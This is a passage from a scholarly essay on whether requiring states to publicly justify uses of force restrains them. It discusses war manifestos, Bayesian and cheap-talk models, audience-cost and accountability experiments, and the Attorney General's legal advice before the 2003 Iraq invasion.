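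States have also broadened the "self" in self-defence. Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in 1976 is the classic case of a state using force abroad to protect its citizens. During the Cold War both superpowers invoked self-defence for operations to install or keep friendly governments, and the United States has used it to justify drone strikes. In Hurd's view, states now invoke self-defence to protect their interests and not just their territory, which brings them close to the nineteenth-century idea that a sovereign may answer any harm with force.

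He explains the growth by the way lawyers read the Charter. To interpret terms such as "armed attack", lawyers look to past practice, and the practice of the strongest states counts most. An excuse that other states tolerated in one war becomes a precedent for the next. Eventually, he argues, the ban becomes "infrangible", meaning that no state can break it, because a state that fights for its own security automatically complies.

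That last step goes too far, as his own examples show. He notes that critics widely condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal, and that the ICJ rejected the American claim of self-defence in *Nicaragua*. He also says that claiming an act is legal does not make it lawful. A more modest version of the view is consistent with these cases. It holds that a state's own account of what its security requires weighs heavily in legal argument, and that governments have more claims available than the 1945 text gave them.

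Hurd also gives only partial support to the view that legal talk is worthless. He believes that governments work hard to claim legality because it brings them political support, and he says that this puts him at odds with realists who dismiss international law. He accepts the implication that lacking legal cover hurts a government. He writes that governments find it harder to do things they can hardly justify legally, and that the Charter makes wars for profit or conquest harder to undertake. A sceptic who uses his account of permission must therefore accept some limited restraint.

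### Why leaders prefer a treaty to a speech

In his study of Suez and Grenada, Rapp asked whether legal language is just a convenience for leaders or part of how they make decisions. He predicted that leaders would look first for a written agreement, even one only loosely relevant, then turn to customary law if they found none, and use reasons from outside the law last. He tested this by examining how British and American decision-makers arrived at their justifications for the two interventions. In both cases they appeared to prefer justifications based on written law.

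His explanation is that law is so pervasive that leaders feel compelled to present their conduct as legal, and that a written text offers a standard other states already share. He thinks leaders cannot reinterpret the law endlessly, because there are limits to what those states will accept.

The US invasion of Grenada shows how loosely a justification can fit the facts. The United States relied partly on the treaty of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, a regional body, which provided for collective defence against outside aggression. But the United States was not a party to the treaty, and the trouble on the island had begun with a coup within Grenada's own government. If the audience accepted this justification, its standards were low.

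Yet pure cheap talk does not explain the ranking. If all justifications worked equally well, leaders would use the easiest, and a speech about freedom takes less work than searching for a suitable treaty. Leaders behave as if some listeners can tell the difference. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of two Cold War interventions by Western powers, both of which went ahead.

### Four and a half centuries of reasons for war

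Sceptics can draw on a much longer record than the Article 51 letters. From the end of the fifteenth century, European rulers published *war manifestos*, which set out their legal reasons for going to war. *War Manifestos*, a 2018 law review article by Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, describes a collection of more than 350, dating from 1492 to 1945. The collection includes only documents that a sovereign issued publicly to justify war against another sovereign. Most ran to six or seven pages of plain language, and some rulers hired the best writers of their day to draft them.

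More than twenty assistants read the manifestos and recorded the reasons. Rulers cited self-defence, broken treaties, unpaid debts, damage to property, disputed inheritances, threats to trade, religion, ill-treated diplomats and the balance of power. Most gave several reasons at once.

A sceptic will see centuries of rationalisation in these manifestos. With so many causes available, a ruler who wanted a war could usually find one that fitted. The law also let the winner keep his gains whether or not his cause was good. President Polk justified the 1846 war with Mexico partly by Mexico's unpaid debts, and the later American claim to California did not depend on whether that was a sound reason. Rulers also did not need a manifesto to fight. The collection has none from the European powers between 1802 and 1815, the years of Napoleon's wars.

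France's 1719 manifesto for war with Spain fits Posner and Goldsmith's view. It opened by declaring that kings answer for their actions only to God, then said that the king would publish his motives anyway, for the sake of his glory and his people's tranquillity. Louis XV was eight years old, so his ministers were responsible for the manifesto. They denied that they owed anyone an explanation but gave one because it was useful.

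The war of 1870 between France and Prussia is another example, since both claimed a just cause. A historian in the volume that Völkerrechtsblog reviews took these claims as evidence that states already regarded wars of expansion as unjustified. De Rycke objects that Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chancellor, made a policy of such wars and provoked the French declaration of war by editing a telegram to make it more insulting. De Rycke argues that public justifications are only partial evidence of what a state believed. Historians should check them against cabinet minutes, internal memoranda and diplomatic letters.

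Hathaway and colleagues answer the general suspicion of justifications by arguing that the law determined which reasons a ruler could offer. A sovereign might want a piece of land because it was valuable, but "'I want it' was not a legally cognizable claim". He needed a legal ground such as a debt, a marriage contract or a broken treaty. They add that publishing a bad argument exposed him to disapproval, and that this limited his capacity to start wars. But manifestos, like the Article 51 letters, leave out the wars that rulers abandoned.

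Hathaway and colleagues' strongest evidence against this view is the *counter-manifesto*, in which the threatened sovereign answered the charges. Most of these answers rebutted each point and added grievances of their own, and war followed. In other cases the threatened state admitted fault, gave way or offered money, and in a few the exchange ended in a lasting peace. But a manifesto told the threatened state both what its opponent wanted and that its opponent was ready to invade, so the threat of force may have produced these settlements. The order of events is also not always clear. Hathaway and colleagues cite an Anglo-Dutch exchange of 1673 as a case in which the two sides failed to agree and went to war, but England had declared that war in 1672.

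Rulers also had a reason to write manifestos that did not depend on any earthly audience. At a time when every European ruler professed to believe in God, a sovereign who launched an unjust war endangered his soul, and Hathaway and colleagues think that manifestos helped to settle his conscience. A ruler who believed this could not deceive God with a pretext, but he could still deceive himself, and such a long list of causes must have made that easy.

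Bismarck's telegram is also stronger evidence against the sceptics than it first seems. According to De Rycke, he provoked France because he expected that the southern German states would then help him and the other great powers would stay out. So it mattered to him who appeared to have started the war, as it does to the states Gurantz describes, which provoke incidents to get an excuse.

Whether having to give a reason restrains a state seems to depend on how many reasons are available. In 1700, a king could lawfully go to war over a distant family claim to a throne, which a government could not do today. Most of the old lawful causes disappeared after the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, and the UN Charter of 1945. Legal reasons for using force should therefore be harder to invent now, unless states have stretched self-defence far enough to replace the causes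 the Charter removed.

### What a listener should believe

How much a justification should change an observer's mind can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that other governments think there is a 40 per cent chance that a claim of self-defence is genuine before they have heard any reasons. Let *a* be the share of genuine claimants who can produce a respectable justification, and *b* the share of insincere ones who can. After seeing a justification, the observers' belief should be

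0.4 × *a* / (0.4 × *a* + 0.6 × *b*).

We can assume for now that every genuine claimant can produce a justification, so that *a* = 1. Out of 100 claimants, 40 are genuine and 60 are not, and the result depends entirely on how many of the 60 can produce one too.

| Insincere claimants who can produce a justification | Justifications from genuine claimants | Justifications from insincere claimants | Belief that the claim is genuine |
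|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Half | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| One in ten | 40 | 6 | 87% |

The top row shows the case Posner and Goldsmith describe, in which every state writes the letter and nobody learns anything from it. A longer or more learned letter does not help if insincere states can hire equally learned lawyers. A justification is informative to the extent that it is hard to fake. Almost any government can claim to have answered "a continuing threat", but a claim that rockets came from four named sites between midnight and two in the morning is harder to invent, because the neighbour can invite journalists to the sites.

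In the same example, if only one in ten of the 60 insincere governments can produce a justification, the other 54 have to act without one, act on an obviously bad one, or not act. If all 60 can, the duty puts no pressure on any of them. Observers therefore learn more from a justification that is hard to fake, and needing one gives insincere governments more reason to hold back, but only if observers act against governments that fail to produce one.

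The calculation assumed that honest states can always explain themselves, but an honest state may have learned of an attack from a spy it cannot expose. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the 40 genuine claimants can publish a justification, along with half of the 60 insincere ones. Observers should then put the chance that a claim is genuine at 52 per cent (32 out of 62) if the state publishes a justification and 21 per cent (8 out of 38) if it stays silent. They learn less from the letters, and they would think the eight honest governments that kept quiet were probably lying.

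If Hurd is right about state practice, *b* also rises over time, because each stretched claim that others tolerate makes it easier for the next insincere government to make a similar one. A letter that would have raised an observer's confidence from 40 to 87 per cent in one decade might raise it only to 57 per cent in a later one.

### When costless words still inform

A statement can be informative even when the speaker loses nothing by making it, according to the same branch of economics that sceptics rely on. In a 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an informed speaker who can send any message without penalty, and a listener who cannot verify it but then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the message can carry information if the two parties' interests are close enough, though usually only imprecisely.

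Suppose the government in the border case reports to an ally, which decides how much help to send. The severity of the threat is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the government knows it. The ally wants its help to match the severity. The government always wants 0.1 more help than that.

If the ally took exact figures at face value, a government facing a threat of 0.3 would report 0.4, and the ally would soon stop believing exact figures. But it can still believe two broad messages, "minor" for threats below 0.3 and "serious" for threats above it. The ally responds to each by sending the average for that range, which is 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". A government facing 0.2 wants 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "minor". A government facing 0.4 wants 0.5, so it truthfully says "serious". A government facing exactly 0.3 wants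 0.4, halfway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages.

The government can send any message without penalty, even a lie. Its messages are still believable because it wants neither too much help for a small problem nor too little for a large one. The messages become less informative as the two sides' interests diverge. In this version of the model, once the government wants 0.25 more help than the ally thinks right, the ally should ignore anything it says. The coordinating navies have the same interests, so their exact statements are credible.

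In a 2010 article, Robert Trager extended the point to adversaries. A state that receives a threat, even in private, may arm itself, look for new allies or break off friendly relations. A government that foresees this will threaten only over something it cares about, so the other side can learn from the threat even though making it takes little effort. A legal justification can have the same effect. If the border government claims a right to strike whenever it feels unsafe, every neighbour has reason to prepare for an attack. A government that does not want its neighbours to arm will therefore claim a narrower right.

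Posner and Goldsmith's conclusion therefore holds best between rivals with little in common, when the words provoke no reaction, and less well for a state that explains itself to allies whose help it needs. An Article 51 letter goes to both kinds of reader at once, and the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that addressing two audiences together can change what each should believe. Sometimes a speaker who would lie to each listener in private tells both the truth in public, because a lie that pleased one would harm the speaker's standing with the other. In other cases, the presence of a second listener means the first can no longer believe a message it would have believed in private.

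Cheap talk can also restrain a state through the listener's response. In the example, a government that truthfully calls the threat minor gets help worth 0.15, which may be too little for it to strike all twelve sites.

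## Whether audiences punish weak or broken justifications

A duty to explain can restrain a government through its audience only if the audience penalises bad explanations. The argument for restraint therefore assumes that this penalty, *L* in the threshold model, is substantial, while the cheap-talk argument assumes it is close to zero. Some political scientists have tried to find out how large it is by asking people how they would react to invented crises, and others have checked the theory against real crises.

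A justification may be weak from the start, because the rule does not cover the act or the facts are doubtful. It can also start out sound and break later, as when the army in the border case stays after the rocket fire ends. Experiments on empty threats are relevant to broken justifications, and those on alleged breaches of law to weak ones. Neither set of experiments quite reproduces the case of a state that gives a legal reason and then stops acting on it.

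### Leaders who go back on their word

The penalty is hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy one will avoid it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Respondents read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the American president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to drive the invaders back and then did nothing. The neighbour got no help in either version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Tomz found that respondents thought worse of the president who made the threat. This held across a wide range of conditions, and the penalty rose with the level of escalation.

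That comparison mixes disapproval of the president for breaking his word with disapproval of him for making the threat at all. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that part of the penalty is for the threat itself. If they are right, the penalty for inconsistency alone, which is the part relevant to broken justifications, is smaller than the total.

The penalty also has to be large enough to change a decision. Trager and Lynn Vavreck objected that Tomz had not compared it with what a president loses by going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. Respondents approved most when the foreign state gave way. Trager and Vavreck also found that, until fighting begins, the president controls how large the audience cost will be. If the same is true of legal reasons, a government can set its own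 penalty by choosing its words. For example, saying that it is acting "in response to rocket fire" risks less than promising to leave on the day the fire stops.

A leader can also reduce the penalty afterwards. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz studied presidents who back down and explain that new information has changed their minds. According to Morse and Pratt's *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), they found that citizens often forgive a broken commitment if they see the change as a prudent response to new circumstances. That leniency is sensible, since an audience that forgave nothing would hold governments to their mistakes, but the government usually controls the information. An army sent in to stop rockets can announce, once they stop, that it has found tunnels and must stay. Voters may be less forgiving of a government that cites new information in order to stay than of the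 retreating leaders in Levendusky and Horowitz's study.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience cost theory implicitly assumes a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably know how a leader's policy turned out. Bearce and Cook (2015) described the results of earlier tests on individual citizens, including those by Tomz and by Levendusky and Horowitz, as somewhat mixed.

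### What happened in real crises

Historical studies give the theory less support. Jack Snyder, whose account of blowback Goodman relied on, and Erica Borghard examined past crises in their 2011 article "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound". They argued that leaders seldom make unambiguous threats, because they want to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches an earlier statement. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People who worried about national honour or a reputation for resolve mostly did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen great-power crises and reported in 2012 that he had found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

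A defender of the theory can answer that leaders avoid clear threats because they fear the penalty. Crises in which a leader was punished would then be rare for the same reason that letters about abandoned operations are missing. This reply is fair, but it gives little support to the claim that public reasons restrain states, because a leader who speaks vaguely to avoid the penalty keeps his freedom to act. Many Article 51 letters are so vague that critics can later hold almost nothing in them against the government.

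Snyder and Borghard's finding about doves suggests another limit. A public that wanted the army out of the strip will not punish the government for leaving early, whatever the letter promised, and a public that wanted to keep the strip will not mind the army staying. A broken justification would then reduce support for the government only among people who had no strong view of the policy, or who opposed it and wanted to quote the government's words against it.

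### Opinion about breaches of law

People might care more about legality than about a leader's consistency. In *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, Wallace (2013) reported an experiment in two national US surveys on torture, a subject on which many people put national security first. Legal commitments had a discernible effect on support for torture, and the effect was strongest when the pressure to use it was greatest. It made little difference how binding the commitment was. Respondents reacted much more to how precise the rules were and whether third parties had a role in enforcing them. Political ideology also mattered, in directions that varied with the agreement's design. However, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg reported in 2016 that violations of the law on torture did not shift public support.

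If Wallace's result carries over to duties to explain, the words "legally binding" would engage the public less than a requirement to state precise facts and an outsider who can check them.

Attitudes to foreign forces are a better guide to what other countries might do to a state. In 2019 researchers surveyed 2,009 Americans, 2,198 Britons and 2,051 French people about an invented civil war between a government and an armed opposition group. Each respondent learned of reports that the government's forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, and of a separate report about the opposition. The researchers converted approval of each side's conduct to a scale from 0 to 1.

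| Country | Government violates the law | Government complies | Opposition violates the law | Opposition complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

These gaps are large for a change of one word. Respondents also judged each side on its own conduct rather than comparing it with its enemy's.

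Support for policy action changed less. On a seven-point scale from imposing sanctions to sending aid, news that the foreign government had complied raised the average from 4.5 to 5.0 in the United States, from 4.6 to 5.0 in France and from 4.2 to 5.0 in Britain. Support for military intervention on that government's behalf rose from 14 to 17 per cent in France and from 12 to 16 per cent in Britain, and did not rise significantly in the United States.

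Respondents' concern for law persisted when their own country had something at stake, which counts against the assumption that law matters only when nothing else does. In a follow-up with 549 Americans in March 2024, some read that the war strongly affected American security and economic interests. Among them, compliance raised approval of the foreign government from 0.35 to 0.55, compared with 0.43 to 0.53 among those who read that little was at stake. The war was still hypothetical, however.

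Everyone in that experiment heard about the breach from a neutral report, and the accused side never replied. Real governments do reply, and a duty to give reasons obliges them to.

### What an answer does to the penalty

In their 2022 article, Morse and Pratt had tested what a government gains by answering an accusation at home. In May 2020 they asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that a future American government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons, and that the treaty's expert body had said so publicly. Some respondents learned nothing about the government's reaction. Others read one of several answers:

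- The government apologised, or promised to follow the rules more closely.
- It announced that it had fired a low-level official who had ignored its policy.
- It put American interests ahead of international law, or denied that the expert body had any authority to judge the United States.

Every type of answer won the government more support than silence did, but the answers improved its image in different ways. After an apology or a promise, the share of respondents who expected further violations fell from over 60 per cent to 45 per cent. An attack on the treaty or its experts made respondents expect more violations, but it also strengthened their belief that the government looks after its own citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. No answer removed the damage entirely, and the government did best when the experts later found that it had complied. Morse and Pratt caution that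 this result may overstate the benefit of compliance, because respondents had first read an accusation and then an acquittal.

Apologising and dismissing an official are not legal justifications. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question, run on about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Respondents read about an unnamed foreign country whose troops may have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties, and about a government that had allegedly locked up members of opposition groups without charge. Some learned that the government declined to comment. Others read a denial, an attack on the rule itself, or a claim that the rule did not apply in the circumstances, which Morse and Pratt call an applicability challenge. Some of those who read an answer then read a reply from a United Nations expert body.

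Finally, respondents rated four possible reactions by their own government: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties, and material help for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one measure of willingness to punish. The table shows the change in that measure compared with a government that declined to comment, with the two scenarios combined.

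| The government's answer | Its words in the invasion scenario | Change in willingness to punish | After the UN reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Separatists in the neighbouring country did it | −0.16 | Back to about the "no comment" level |
| Attack on the rule | Old limits on force do not suit modern threats | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| Applicability challenge | Emergency action is justified against countries that harbour terrorists | −0.28 | About −0.18 |

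The denial worked by making people less certain that the government was responsible. The applicability challenge reduced their outrage without changing their certainty. The attack on the rule did not reduce outrage and made respondents more certain that the government was responsible, which is unsurprising since it had admitted the invasion.

A fall of 0.28 is roughly a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. Morse and Pratt compare this effect with those of other facts that people use to judge a foreign state. A one-sentence excuse changed the wish to punish about 50 per cent more than the country's record of complying with international law did, and more than three times as much as whether it was a democracy.

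Only the applicability challenge closely resembles a legal justification. States regularly claim self-defence against countries that shelter terrorists, and a foreign ministry could put the sentence in an Article 51 letter almost unchanged. As far as the respondents could tell, it was also a poor argument, because the UN experts called the invasion a flagrant violation and said that worries about terrorism did not excuse it. Even so, the justification kept almost two thirds of its benefit, and respondents punished the government less than they would have if it had stayed silent.

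Morse and Pratt offer two guesses about why a UN rebuttal could undo the effect of a denial but not of an excuse. Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or people may change their minds about facts more easily. The UN's reputation does not seem to explain this. Telling some respondents that critics accuse the UN of bias made no significant difference, and in an earlier version of the experiment it did not consistently matter whether the rebuttal came from an expert body or from the Security Council.

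Every respondent already knew about the alleged invasion, so in the threshold model *p*, the chance that somebody notices, was effectively 1 throughout. Only *L*, the penalty, could vary, and giving a reason lowered it. For an act as visible as an invasion, a duty to explain may therefore help the government that has to comply with it. For a smaller operation, the duty also raises *p*. With the earlier figures, the explanation would have to cut *L* by more than two thirds, from 30 to below 10, before the state gained from having to give it. Morse and Pratt's measure has no natural zero, so it cannot show how close a good excuse comes to that.

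Those who think a duty to justify restrains states can also point out that a government relying on false factual claims loses its advantage as soon as a credible body contradicts them. This supports requiring states to give facts that outsiders can check, rather than letting them satisfy the duty with a legal conclusion alone.

### Officials as an audience

The public may be the wrong audience to ask, because Guzman's theory of reputation is about other governments and Johnstone's interpretive community consists of people who know the law. In late 2024 Morse and Pratt repeated their experiment with officials from foreign and defence ministries. They messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users and recruited 285 officials, 56 per cent of them American. Most held mid-level posts, such as desk officer.

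The officials reacted much as the public had. Applicability challenges clearly reduced their willingness to punish, denials probably did (the result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance), and attacks on the rule did not. The UN's reply again cancelled the effect of the denial but only weakened that of the applicability challenge. The effects were somewhat larger than among the public, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't suggest that officials penalise a weak legal excuse more heavily than the public does.

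The results also hint that officials from different countries respond to different justifications. Among officials from richer Western states, the applicability challenge cut willingness to punish by 0.64, about three quarters of a standard deviation, while officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria hardly responded to it. Denials affected the second group but not the Westerners. Morse and Pratt treat the contrast as only suggestive because neither difference between the groups was significant in so small a sample. If the contrast is real, a state that needs Western support has good reason to send a legal argument, but the same argument will do little for it elsewhere.

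Only 2 per cent of the people Morse and Pratt contacted took part, and they may differ from colleagues who ignored the message. Unlike members of an interpretive community, the officials read a one-sentence claim alone, without a legal adviser, a file of evidence or colleagues from other countries arguing against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about first reactions than about how a ministry reaches a position over several weeks.

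### Lies and double standards

Audiences punish leaders only under some conditions, even for lying about the reason for a war, which should be the easiest failure to punish. Sarah Maxey's 2021 article *Limited Spin* examines when the public punishes leaders who lie about military action. Morse and Pratt report no extra penalty for a government whose denial the UN had contradicted. If that is typical, a government that has already acted risks little by issuing a false denial.

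Something similar happened in practice when the journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared in October 2018. The Saudi government denied any involvement. The UN's human rights office called for an independent inquiry, and the government soon had to change its story. Khashoggi was already dead by then, so exposure could affect only what the government said next.

Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, tested part of the theory of hypocrisy costs in two experiments with Americans. She considered whether a government that condemns abuses abroad makes its own citizens stricter about abuses at home, since they would not want their country to look hypocritical. She also considered whether it might have the opposite effect through what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel freer to behave badly.

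Respondents who read that the American government had criticised a foreign violator approved of the government more and thought it more committed to human rights. They also became modestly more tolerant of some possible violations in the United States, which fits moral licensing better than a fear of hypocrisy. Criticising others is different from justifying one's own acts, so this does not show that legal reasons have the same effect. But it gives some reason to doubt that people automatically hold a government to the principles it announces, and talking about law may even make them more tolerant of a government that breaks it.

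*Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* (Millar, 2024) is a theoretical paper that criticises the charge of hypocrisy on other grounds. Millar argues that the charge makes sense only for a critic who accepts the principle at stake, because it confirms that the principle is worth keeping. It also moves attention from the harm to the character of the accused. She gives the example of a 1954 letter to the *New York Times* that called the Soviet Union hypocritical for ratifying the Genocide Convention while killing and imprisoning its own peoples. The writer objected to the ratification as much as to the deaths, and the United States did not ratify the convention itself until 1988.

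She adds that the charge works only on a target that cares about its image as a principled actor, and that an accuser whom others see as hypocritical will struggle to get the charge accepted. She therefore thinks it is better suited to reform within the existing order than to changing that order, and more useful to the powerful than its reputation as a "weapon of the weak" suggests.

Part of this argument supports the case for restraint. A critic who wants a state to obey the rule it cited has no reason to mind that the charge strengthens the rule. Millar finds it odd that an Iranian official invoked human rights against the United States in 2022, but a rival can embarrass a state that claims to believe in a principle even if the rival does not.

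Her point about consistency is more damaging. A state can answer a charge of hypocrisy by changing its words to match its conduct. When critics point out that the rockets have stopped, the border government could withdraw, but it could also restore consistency without any restraint by announcing a broader reason for staying.

### From survey answers to government conduct

In their 2022 article, Morse and Pratt set out what has to happen before a government loses support at home over a violation. Someone has to detect the breach and make it public, and voters have to blame the government for it, think worse of the government as a result, and then act in a way that hurts it. Survey experiments satisfy the first condition by telling every respondent about the breach. They measure immediate reactions and end before anyone votes, imposes sanctions or cancels an arms sale. Respondents give up nothing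 by ticking "support" for economic penalties against an unnamed country. They might well answer differently if the country were an ally or a gas supplier, or if their own party defended it.

The experiments also assign the government's answer at random. This is a great advantage, because real governments choose the excuse that suits their case, and an observer cannot tell whether a mild reaction is due to the excuse or to the case. But the experiments leave out the government's decision about how to act, which is what matters here. They compare reactions to a government that gives a reason with reactions to one that says nothing, so they cannot show whether a government would have struck four sites instead of twelve if it had known it would have to explain itself.

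Evidence about conduct has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to isolate the effect of opinion. Researchers have found that combatants who depend on democracies abroad are less inclined to commit abuses. They may worry about foreign opinion, or democracies may prefer to support the less abusive side to begin with. Morse and Pratt cite the American treatment of terrorist suspects after 2001 as a case in which opinion mattered. The Bush administration argued that its interrogation methods were lawful, support for the war on terror fell sharply in many countries, 14 states had withdrawn their troops from Iraq by early 2005, and American policy eventually moved back towards compliance. But governments had other reasons to leave Iraq, and the administration used its legal arguments for years before the policy changed.

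The most serious gap concerns what officials expect. The risk of a penalty restrains a government only if ministers consider it before they act, and they can misjudge the public. A minister who overestimates the outcry may cancel a strike that voters would have forgiven, and one who never thinks about voters may go ahead with a strike they would have punished. Surveys of voters don't show when this happens, because they don't measure what ministers believed when they made the decision.

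## Whether the legal reasons come before the decision

A justification can restrain a decision only if somebody feels the need for it while the decision is still open. In the border case, a lawyer who sees the plan at noon can object to eight of the twelve sites, but one who first hears of it the next morning can only defend what the army has done. Surveys of voters cannot show what ministers had in mind when they decided, so the evidence has to come from inside governments.

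Government papers sometimes show whether legal reasons shaped a decision or were added afterwards. The most useful are dated papers, such as legal advice written before the order went out, an early plan with targets that the final plan lacks, or a minute in which someone gives the law as the reason for dropping them. Early advice is the strongest evidence of restraint if it was unwelcome and the plan then changed. If the advice changed and the plan did not, the sceptics have the better explanation, which is that the law was used to rationalise the decision.

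A war also involves many decisions, taken at different times. After ministers decide whether to fight, they still have to decide where, alongside whom and for how long, so legal work that comes too late to affect the first decision can still affect the others.

### Experiments on having to explain oneself

Psychologists have tested whether it matters when people work out their reasons. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four issues then controversial in the United States, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their views to a stranger in a recorded conversation, and only some of them knew whether the stranger was liberal or conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before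 stating a position, and others did so afterwards.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A paragraph that simply condemned execution as barbaric scored 1, and one that weighed disgust at a crime against the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
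| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways than people who stayed anonymous, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position. Once they had taken a position, expecting to explain it made their thinking simpler. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, and it closely resembles rationalisation.

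People who knew their audience's views reported views closer to them. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.49 and those expecting a conservative 4.37. This shift occurred only when they had written down their thoughts first. The researchers infer that many had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had persuaded themselves, rather than just pretending to agree.

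All the participants who had to explain their views knew this before taking a position, but knowing it made no significant difference to the positions of those who wrote their thoughts afterwards. The American officials who planned the strike of January 2020 presumably also knew in advance that Washington would have to write to the Security Council. If officials resemble these participants, that knowledge would have changed little unless something made them work through the reasons before they committed themselves.

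Lerner and Tetlock's review of the wider research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), reached a similar conclusion. People think more critically when they expect to answer to an audience whose views they do not know, but people who are called to account after committing themselves defend what they did. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said the kind that does also requires people to respect the audience and to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

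That last condition is hard for a government to meet in a crisis, when its leaders have been making speeches for months. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) also lists ways that accountability makes judgment worse, such as by leading people to put more into a failing course because they have already invested so much in it.

Later experiments are less encouraging about accountability in general. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* confirms the point about timing: its review of earlier work found benefits only when people felt accountable before they began the task. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias in Moral Character Judgments* found that accountability had no significant effect on moral judgments, and cites a meta-analysis in which the effects of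 accountability varied greatly with who asked for an account and how. None of these studies involved a cabinet, and more complex thinking does not necessarily lead to a better or more lawful decision, but the studies suggest what to look for in the records of a real war.

### The Attorney General and the invasion of Iraq

Britain's decision to invade Iraq in March 2003 is unusually well documented. In 2009 Gordon Brown, Tony Blair's successor as prime minister, announced the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, a former civil servant. The inquiry published its report in July 2016, and its *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* traces the legal advice through the months before the war. The most important adviser was the Attorney General, Lord (Peter) Goldsmith, not the Goldsmith who wrote with Posner.

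The legal argument starts with Resolution 678, in which the Security Council authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait from Iraqi occupation. Resolution 687 suspended that authority in 1991, on conditions that included Iraq's disarmament. In November 2002 Resolution 1441 found Iraq in material breach of those conditions, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and provided for the Council to meet if it failed. The resolution left open whether the Council then had to decide anything. According to what lawyers call the revival argument, no further decision was needed, because another Iraqi breach would revive the 1990 authority.

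The dispute was largely about who could make the determination. When Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said that the Council had in effect told Iraq to "comply or else", Goldsmith answered that the question was who would decide the "or else". He thought at first that only the Council could, but his view changed over the next four months.

| Date | Goldsmith's position |
|---|---|
| 11–12 November 2002 | Pessimistic about a legal basis for force without a second resolution |
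| Mid-January 2003 | A further resolution is necessary |
| 27 February | A "reasonable case" exists without one, though a second resolution would be preferable |
| 7 March | The same in writing, with a warning that a court might well disagree |
| 13 March | The "better view" is that force is lawful without a further resolution |
| 17 March | A short public answer sets out the legal basis |

The early entries show that legal doubts reached Downing Street in good time. Three days after the Council adopted the resolution, Goldsmith phoned Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, and offered to advise immediately. Powell assured him that Downing Street knew his views and suggested a meeting before Christmas. The formal request for advice was sent on 9 December and made clear that Goldsmith should not reply at once.

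Meanwhile, Blair told the House of Commons in January that a second resolution would not be necessary in some circumstances, for example if a state vetoed one unreasonably. The inquiry found that his statements that month were at odds with the draft advice he had received, as Green and Samuel note in *The Chilcot Report*. Blair later told the inquiry that he had been speaking politically and not as a lawyer. Even so, he had committed himself publicly before he had a legal opinion that supported his position.

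Goldsmith had new information before he changed his mind in February. In his advice of 7 March, which the Guardian later printed as *Full text* (2005), he told Blair that Straw and Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, had given him useful background on how states had negotiated the resolution. On 10 February he also went to Washington to meet American lawyers. The British and American negotiators maintained that they had been careful to secure wording that did not require another resolution. Negotiating history can properly guide the reading of an ambiguous text, but this history came from only one side of the negotiation, and Goldsmith had first read the text as requiring another resolution.

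The last change is harder to explain by new information. On 11 March ministers and officials were concerned that the advice did not clearly indicate that force would be lawful. After the meeting Admiral Boyce, on behalf of the armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, on behalf of the civil service, asked Goldsmith for a definite answer, which he gave two days later. The inquiry's key findings for those days include the requests for certainty but no new evidence about the resolution.

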